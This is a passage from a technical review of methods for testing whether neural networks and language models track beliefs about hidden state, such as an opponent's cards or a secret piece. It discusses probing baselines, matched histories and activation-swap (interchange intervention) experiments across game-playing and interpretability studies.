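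The records *bbbbaaab* and *baaabbbb* both contain three bluffs in eight jacks. The probability that the opponent will bet their next jack is 0.513 after the first record and 0.284 after the second. If the agent holds a queen and the opponent bets, the probability that the opponent has a king is 0.66 after the first record and 0.78 after the second, so the agent should call in the first case and fold in the second. An agent that used the overall rate of three in eight would put the probability of a king at 0.73 and call both times. A leaky count would lead to the same choices as the exact belief, so other pairs would be needed to rule it out.

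### A poker model without a card baseline

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for beliefs in a transformer trained on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em, a game in which players combine private cards with shared cards on the table. The simulated players bet according to their chances of winning and their individual styles, so the betting carried information about their private cards.

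A non-linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. The visible cards determine this category, so it is not hidden. To study uncertainty, Kamel and colleagues used equity, a player's estimated chance of winning. They removed every private card except the first player's from the input and trained a non-linear probe to predict simulated estimates of equity. Its predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.59.

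Kamel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model formed its own representation of uncertain hand strength. But the visible cards already predict equity, and they do not compare the probe with a predictor that has only those cards. If the simulations dealt the opponents' cards at random regardless of the betting, the visible cards would fully determine equity, apart from noise. A predictor with only those cards could then match the best possible score, so even a perfect probe score would not be evidence that the model infers anything about the opponents.

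Equity was also easiest to read in the early layers and became harder after about the fifth. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that the next prediction does not need. But the same pattern would appear if the probe were calculating equity from cards that the early layers had just encoded. A more informative test would use two histories with the same visible cards but different betting, and probe for the chance of winning given both the cards and the betting, as in the Kuhn example with the queen.

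### Language models in games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did include a baseline from the raw observations. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game: a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players and twenty cards; The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word; and a repeated game in which each player chose between actions A and B, with payoffs given in a table. Linear probes read hidden quantities from the activations just before the model chose its action, and were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons.

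The baseline was a linear predictor that received the past actions, the payoffs and any other facts given in the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues ran it only on Llama in the repeated A-or-B games:

| Hidden quantity | Baseline compared with the probe |
|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays A | Almost as good |
| The equilibrium strategies for the payoff table | No better than chance; the probe did well |
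| Which of two types the opponent is | No better than chance; the probe did better |

The opponent's strategy was fixed, so counting its actions is enough to estimate how often it plays A, and the probe gives little reason to believe that the model did more than count. The payoff table determines the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not a belief about a hidden state. For the opponent's type, Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model had transformed the observations and not merely stored them.

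That conclusion is reasonable, but here too the exact belief depends only on the counts of A and B and the probabilities in the prompt. In one of their prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each B divides them by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.9. A linear predictor cannot compute the belief from the counts and probabilities, because it would have to multiply the counts by numbers that change from game to game. Its failure shows that the model did some calculation, but not that it kept anything about the past actions other than their counts. There was no such baseline for poker, so it is unclear how much the probes there depended on visible information.

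When order is irrelevant, the natural test is to compare two histories that support the same belief. The action sequences ABBBBBBA and BBBAABBB have equal counts, so they support the same belief about a fixed opponent. In Llama, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to read from the activations, and the middle ones were the hardest. If the model also gives more weight to the actions at either end, its estimate of the opponent should differ between the two sequences.

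Sobotka and colleagues also compared changes in the probe's reading with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Calculating the required changes for poker takes knowledge of the opponent's policy, so they asked each opponent, which was also a language model, how likely it would be to take the observed action with each possible card. In the A-or-B games, the readings changed by about the right amount at first, but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

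One possible explanation is that the model stores the share of A's rather than the difference in evidence. Each new action changes the share less as the history grows, but under Bayes' rule a given action always changes the log odds of the two types by the same amount. An experimenter could test this with histories of different lengths but equal shares. For the two types above, one A in two actions gives the second type a probability of 0.54, while ten in twenty gives it 0.81. If the model stores only the share, its reading should be the same after both.

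### Beliefs that do not guide actions

Belief tracking also requires the model to use the belief. In the A-or-B games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated how much each model would have earned by acting optimally on the belief the probe decoded from its activations. This policy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on the decoded belief would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best action, but it usually gave B a much lower probability when B was best.

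They also added the probe's direction to the activations to push the models toward a chosen belief. In about 70% of the A-or-B games (chance is 50%), this moved the action probabilities closer to those the model gave when the belief was true. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. The probe's direction may be only one part of what controls the action, so this does not prove that the models ignore the hidden quantity.

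The gain in earnings, like the probe result, could come from either a belief or a count of the opponent's actions. The opponent's strategy was fixed, so an agent that only counted those actions could have earned almost as much. In either case, the result shows that the models made poor use of the information they held.

Good actions are also weak evidence that a model holds a belief. When the two types of opponent differed in their payoffs, the probes had trouble identifying the opponent's type, but Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have chosen directly from the past actions and the payoffs, without working out the type. A matched test should therefore measure both the probe's output and the model's action on the same pairs of histories.

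The gap is smaller in some newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its own stated belief would have raised its earnings in 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

A model's stated beliefs can also be badly wrong when it acts. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested language models on a form of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's secretly chosen piece, and each player can sometimes switch to a different secret piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's secret piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures where it had put the probability of taking the secret piece above one-half, and only one was correct. Joshi notes that captures are a biased sample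 because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the secret one. The study did not examine activations, so the model could have represented a better estimate internally.

### Belief networks in game-playing systems

Some systems use a separate network to represent beliefs about hidden state. Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas Hold'em. One network learns to choose moves by playing against itself. A second is trained on those games to predict the hidden pieces, using their true identities, which are available during training. Before each move, the system samples possible arrangements from the belief network, plays out candidate moves on each one and adjusts its move probabilities based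 on the results. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

The system is designed to choose moves based on its belief network, so a matched test mainly needs to check whether the beliefs are accurate. Stratego makes it simple to construct matched histories because bombs and flags can never move. Suppose one unknown piece steps forward and back in the first history, and a different piece does so in the second. The board looks the same afterwards, but a different piece has been ruled out as a bomb or a flag. A network that used only the current board would give the same probabilities after both histories.

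*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) compared agents that use the history of the game with agents that don't. InfoChess is a chess-like game without captures. Players move pieces to see more of the board, and each turn they score the probability they assigned to the actual square of the opponent's king. The simple agents spread their probability evenly over all the squares they couldn't see. Even when the king had just moved out of sight, they treated distant squares as being as likely as nearby ones. Other agents used a small transformer trained to predict the king's position from the whole history, and they scored higher on average.

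The transformer had learned from games between agents that moved at random or tried to see as many squares as possible. When it faced an agent trained by reinforcement learning, its predictions of its observations became less accurate late in the game. Murphy suggests that this opponent moved in ways the transformer had not learned to predict. The transformer may have been tracking a belief that would be correct against its training opponents but was wrong against this one. In a matched test, an experimenter should therefore calculate beliefs for the model's training opponents, and test separately how the model adjusts to new ones.

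## Swapping activations between matched histories

To test whether a model uses the belief that a probe reads, an experimenter has to change the part of the activations that carries that belief and check whether the model's predictions change to match. The Othello board edits did this by pushing activations along chosen directions. A swap instead replaces that part with the model's own activations on another history, so each new value is one the model produces itself. With matched histories, the experimenter can say in advance what each swap should do under each hypothesis.

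### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum in some location, and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at that location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activations in place of its own. If the location holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

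This is an interchange intervention. The base is the input on which the altered run takes place, and the source is the input that supplies the activations. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if swapping any of its variables always has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding part of the network:

network(base, with part Z from source) = algorithm(base, with variable V from source).

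Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which this equation holds. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the correspondence only on the pairs tested and does not establish an exact abstraction. Causal abstraction also has several formal definitions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) finds no consensus on when to use each one. The equation above is enough for matched histories.

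Unlike probing, swapping activations detects only information that affects the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

### Finding the subspace

A variable may be spread over many activations that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to report whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden units are

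- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ stored the first input, swapping it would make the answer true. But the new total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. The swap fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden units back gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then restoring the rotation gives the right answer.

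Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swaps of the chosen coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. For a history h and a source h′, the altered activations are

z(h) + P(z(h′) − z(h)),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. The experimenter has to choose the size of the subspace, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

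A perfect score does not show what the subspace contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", but further analysis showed that the subspace held separate representations of the two words. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a network that compared two pairs of objects. There, they could not break down the variables for whether the objects in a pair were equal into representations of the individual objects.

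The same could happen with beliefs. A subspace with many dimensions might hold the last few symbols, and later layers might compute a prediction from them. In the running example, the belief is one number, so one dimension should be enough.

### Two algorithms that usually agree

For the running example, we can write the two hypotheses as algorithms with one internal variable each:

- The belief algorithm computes B, the exact P(L) after the history, and outputs 0.26 + 0.48 × B as the probability that the next symbol is *a*.
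- The count algorithm computes S, the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s. It outputs 0.26 + 0.48 × (the average P(L) among histories with those counts).

Random pairs of histories distinguish poorly between the count algorithm and the belief algorithm. Suppose a network implements the count algorithm exactly, and an experimenter mistakes its count variable for a belief. The experimenter draws random pairs of five-symbol histories, swaps the variable, and checks whether the most probable next symbol matches the belief algorithm's prediction. The interchange accuracy is 91%, even though the network does not track the belief. Errors arise only when the source history is *aaabb*, *aabab*, or one of their mirror images, *bbbaa* and *bbaba*.

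A swap that had no effect would still score 50%, because half of random pairs have the same most probable next symbol.

The problem remains when probabilities are measured instead of the top symbol. For random pairs of four-symbol histories, the changes predicted by the count algorithm explain 88% of the variance in those predicted by the belief algorithm. This figure is the same as the floor in the probing example, because both calculations compare the belief with its average at equal counts.

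Matched pairs remove the overlap. Suppose two histories have equal counts but beliefs on opposite sides of one-half, and the experimenter swaps activations between them in both directions. The counting network gives the same answer each time, so it is right once and wrong once. Its score falls from 91% to 50%, the same as for a swap with no effect.

### The crossed design

The full design uses both kinds of pair and both variables. The table gives the probability of *a* before and after each algorithm receives the source's value of its own variable.

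| Base and source | Belief algorithm, B swapped | Count algorithm, S swapped |
|---|---|---|
| *aaaabbba* and *abbbaaaa* (matched) | 0.487 → 0.716 | 0.571 → 0.571 |
| *aaab* and *baba* (nearly the same belief) | 0.553 → 0.562 | 0.650 → 0.500 |

To run the test on a network, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Train one alignment for B and another for S on ordinary pairs.
2. Move the belief subspace from *abbbaaaa* into *aaaabbba*. If the network tracks the belief and uses this subspace, the probability of *a* should rise from 0.487 to 0.716.
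3. Move the count subspace between the same two histories. This should change nothing, because the counts are equal.
4. Repeat both swaps with *aaab* and *baba*. Now the belief swap should have almost no effect. The count swap should have a large effect only if the network uses counts.
5. Repeat everything in the opposite direction and on many other pairs.

The belief swap on the matched pair and the count swap on the same-belief pair test the hypotheses. The other two swaps check the alignments. For example, if swapping activations in the "count" subspace between histories with equal counts changes the output, that subspace contains something besides counts. If both test swaps change the output, that would suggest the network's predictions combine belief and counts.

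Interchange accuracy discards much of this information because it scores each swap only as right or wrong. A better measure is the slope of the observed change in the probability of *a* against the predicted change, which is 0.48 times the belief gap. This slope should be near 1 for the belief subspace on matched pairs. A network that used a leaky count could also come close to 1, since its prediction would rise from 0.542 to 0.717 between the two running histories. The pair *baaaabb* and *aababab* better distinguishes belief from a leaky count. Moving the belief from the first history to the second should lower the probability of *a* by 0.058, while moving the leaky count should lower it by only 0.004.

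### Later predictions and later layers

Replacing the whole final-layer vector at the last position always produces the source's prediction, whatever algorithm the network uses, so a successful swap there shows only that the output is computed from that vector. Even a small subspace might encode only the next prediction, which determines the belief in the running example.

The zero-one-random process can distinguish a subspace that holds the belief from one that holds only the next prediction. The histories 10 and 01 give the same next prediction, so replacing the belief after 10 with the belief after 01 should leave the next bit at even odds. But if the next bit is 0, the network should then predict another 0 with certainty, where without the swap it would have predicted a 1. Swapping a subspace that held only the next prediction would not change this later prediction.

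Checking predictions over several steps is useful in the running example too. After the swap from *abbbaaaa* into *aaaabbba*, the experimenter can append a *b* without changing any other activations. The probability that *a* comes next should then be 0.55 instead of 0.35. In a recurrent network, this follows if the swapped state is the only memory. A transformer can use attention to recompute the old belief from the original tokens, so a swap may change the next prediction but not later ones. The experimenter should then also swap the activations at the earlier positions that the later steps attend to.

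The experimenter should run the same swaps at every layer, because a failure at one layer may mean only that the network has not computed the belief yet or has already dropped part of it. The random-random-XOR result suggests that the network has dropped part of the belief by the final layer.

### Controls for the swaps

A trained alignment needs to be compared with other subspaces of the same size. A random direction in a 64-dimensional residual stream carries, on average, 1/64 of the difference between two activation vectors. If the output responded in proportion, swapping along a random direction in the running pair would change the probability of *a* by about 0.004, while swapping the belief would change it by 0.229.

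Random subspaces are a weak control because they aren't trained to change the output. Two stronger controls are to run distributed alignment search (DAS) with the beliefs shuffled among the training histories, and to run it on an untrained network. If either alignment does well on new pairs, part of the effect comes from the search itself.

As with probes, the test pairs must come from groups of histories with equal statistics that the search did not use. Another useful test is to swap everything except the belief subspace. If that subspace alone carries the belief, the prediction for the base should stay near 0.487 even though the rest of the vector comes from *abbbaaaa*. If the prediction moves toward 0.716, the network has another copy of the belief or uses something else that differs between the two histories.

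### Permutations and parity

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a design close to matched histories on an extended version of Three Card Monte. Each symbol rearranges three or five objects, and the model must report the order after every step. They trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements and found that the models used two methods. An associative model combines neighbouring rearrangements, then neighbouring groups, so each layer can cover about twice as many steps as the one before. A parity-associative model first computes the parity of the result (whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps), then computes the rest by combining groups.

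Parity is a summary statistic because it depends only on whether a history contains an odd or even number of odd rearrangements. Two histories with the same parity but different final orders are therefore a matched pair for parity.

The researchers took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the model on one, replaced its activations at the first t positions of a layer with those from the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In associative models, the results followed the same pattern whether or not the two final orders had the same parity. At deeper layers, the researchers had to replace activations at exponentially more positions to change the answer, because information about the first rearrangement had moved to later positions.

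In parity-associative models, this pattern appeared only for pairs with equal parity. When the parities differed, replacing earlier positions after about the fifth layer could no longer correct the parity of the answer, because the last position had already computed it. Averaging over the two kinds of pair produced a region where the replacement seemed to restore half of the answer. Separating the pairs showed that it restored most of the answer but not its parity.

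The method a model learned also affected how it generalised. On sequences longer than those in training, parity-associative models kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. Associative models began to get both wrong at the same length, and they usually generalised to longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Li, Guo and Andreas call these patterns necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm. The history always determines the final order, so the experiment tests state tracking without any uncertainty.

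### Lookbacks in stories

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies another kind of belief, namely what a character in a story takes to be true. In a typical story, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes is in a container. The researchers wrote pairs of stories for which different internal variables predict different answers.

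In one pair, the correct answer is "coffee" for the base story and "tea" for the source. The base also mentions beer, in the place where the source mentions tea. If the model's activations at the final token hold the answer, replacing the base's activations with the source's should produce "tea". If they hold only a pointer to where the answer appears in the story, the model should follow the pointer in the base story and say "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore retrieved the drink between layers 52 and 56.

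The "beer" result is strong evidence because "beer" is not the normal answer to either story. It also shows how a test can miss a variable, since an experimenter who expected "tea" at layer 40 would have scored all of those swaps as failures.

Prakash and colleagues also changed whether one character could see the other's actions. Swapping the activations of the sentence about visibility worked at layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both together did. They suggest that the model stores two copies of a reference and compares them, so the copies no longer match if only one is changed. Swapping a belief at a single position could fail for the same reason, even in a network that uses the belief.

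### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating variables on a common set of tasks. They warn that simple ways of sampling pairs can leave out the crucial cases, so they designed pairs for each task. For multiple-choice questions, the base and source can differ in both the position of the correct answer and the letters that label the options. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the model give the base's letter at that position, while copying the answer should make it give the source's letter.

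The table gives interchange accuracy at the best layer for Llama-3.1 8B on elementary science questions.

| What the experimenters swapped | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 72% | 100% |
| Subspace found by DAS | 84% | 99% |

A swap can easily move the letter because some late vector contains the finished answer. Only a more selective swap can separate its position from the other information.

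In another task, the model has to give attributes of cities, such as the continent or language. Mueller and colleagues balanced the base prompts so that half were about the attribute being swapped and half were about something else. A successful swap therefore had to change the answers to the first half and leave the rest unchanged. For continents in Llama, swapping the whole vector scored 53% on average across layers, and DAS scored 75%. The crossed design has a similar balance, because the belief swap should change the output on matched pairs and leave it unchanged on same-belief pairs.

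The benchmark also includes a variable that the methods mostly failed to find, the carry in addition. In 17 + 25, the units digits carry a one into the tens. Replacing that carry with the "no carry" from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS reached only 65% at Llama's best layer, although Llama answered 96% of addition problems correctly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it non-linearly. If a belief swap failed in an accurate predictor, the same two explanations would be possible.

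### Alignments that can fit anything

The second possibility is a reason to replace the rotation with a more flexible map, but Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm. Such a map can compute the algorithm's variables from the activations and place them in separate coordinates. After a swap, its inverse can produce activations that make the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

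One experiment used the task of comparing two pairs of objects. A flexible map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. On trained networks, linear maps did worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but flexible maps did almost perfectly at every layer, so their accuracy didn't show where the network stored the variables. In a language-model task that asks who received an object, a linear map's score roughly followed the model's own progress during training.

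The problem is limited for matched histories because the theorem assumes that the algorithm and the network give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. The count algorithm gives equal predictions after *aaaabbba* and *abbbaaaa*, so if the network's predictions differ, no alignment can make the algorithm match the network. But the theorem still applies to algorithms that give the same outputs in different ways, such as one that updates a belief at each step and one that stores the whole history and computes the belief at the end.

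Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the flexible map on different sets of people's names, it scored poorly on the new ones. This is a reason to hold out whole groups of histories and to start with linear maps. A linear swap also can't change the activations by more than the natural difference between the two runs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) similarly keeps its edits linear so that their size is comparable with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

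Even with a fixed alignment, agreement on ordinary inputs does not establish which algorithm a network implements. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined networks with binary internal variables so that it could run every permitted intervention. Observation could not show which of 64 candidate algorithms was correct, and the intended algorithm mispredicted 52% of interventions on at most two variables.

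### Activations that never occur naturally

Each half of a swapped vector comes from a real run, but the combination may not resemble any activation the network produces on its own. The network's response could then be an artifact of the unfamiliar input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

With random pairs, a swap may combine a belief and statistics that cannot occur together. For example, moving a belief of 0.96 into a history of four *b*'s would combine near-certainty about L with a count of no *a*'s. Matched pairs avoid this conflict because the source is itself a history with the intended combination, which is the base's statistics and a new belief in an equal-statistics pair, or the base's belief and new statistics in a same-belief pair.

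Undeclared features can still conflict. *aaaabbba* has just had three *b*'s in a row and *abbbaaaa* has just had four *a*'s, so the swapped vector may combine a high P(L) with traces of recent *b*'s. Matching more recent symbols reduces the conflict but also shrinks the belief gap. The experimenter can also measure how far each swapped vector lies from the nearest natural one and check whether the effect is as strong for the closest ones. Where possible, the later layers' activations should also resemble those from the source's own run.

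### Failures hidden by an average

An interchange accuracy of 80% could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right on most inputs and useless on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to tell these apart:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment.
3. Draw a point for each input, and connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions.
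4. Look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They tested it on a model trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". An alignment for the final answer scored 0.78 at an intermediate layer. Nearly all the inputs in the successful group had "A and B" false, which makes the answer equal to C. The subspace held C, so it appeared to hold the answer whenever the two were equal. Repeating the procedure for "A and B" recovered the rest of the formula.

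The same thing happened in a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model had to retrieve a name from a list of ten short statements, and the hypothesis was that it used the position of the relevant statement. Swaps worked well for statements near the beginning and end of the list but badly for those in the middle. Only 24% of pairs were connected. A classifier that used position alone selected a group with 90% interchange accuracy, and one that used the model's internal features selected a group with 98%.

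For belief tracking, the points would be histories. In the five-symbol example, the procedure would trace all the counting network's errors to *aaabb*, *aabab* and their mirror images, in which the recent symbols outweigh the majority. An experimenter who saw that pattern would know to generate more such histories, instead of taking 91% to mean the account is nearly correct. Li, Tan and colleagues tested the method mostly on hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large, consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.
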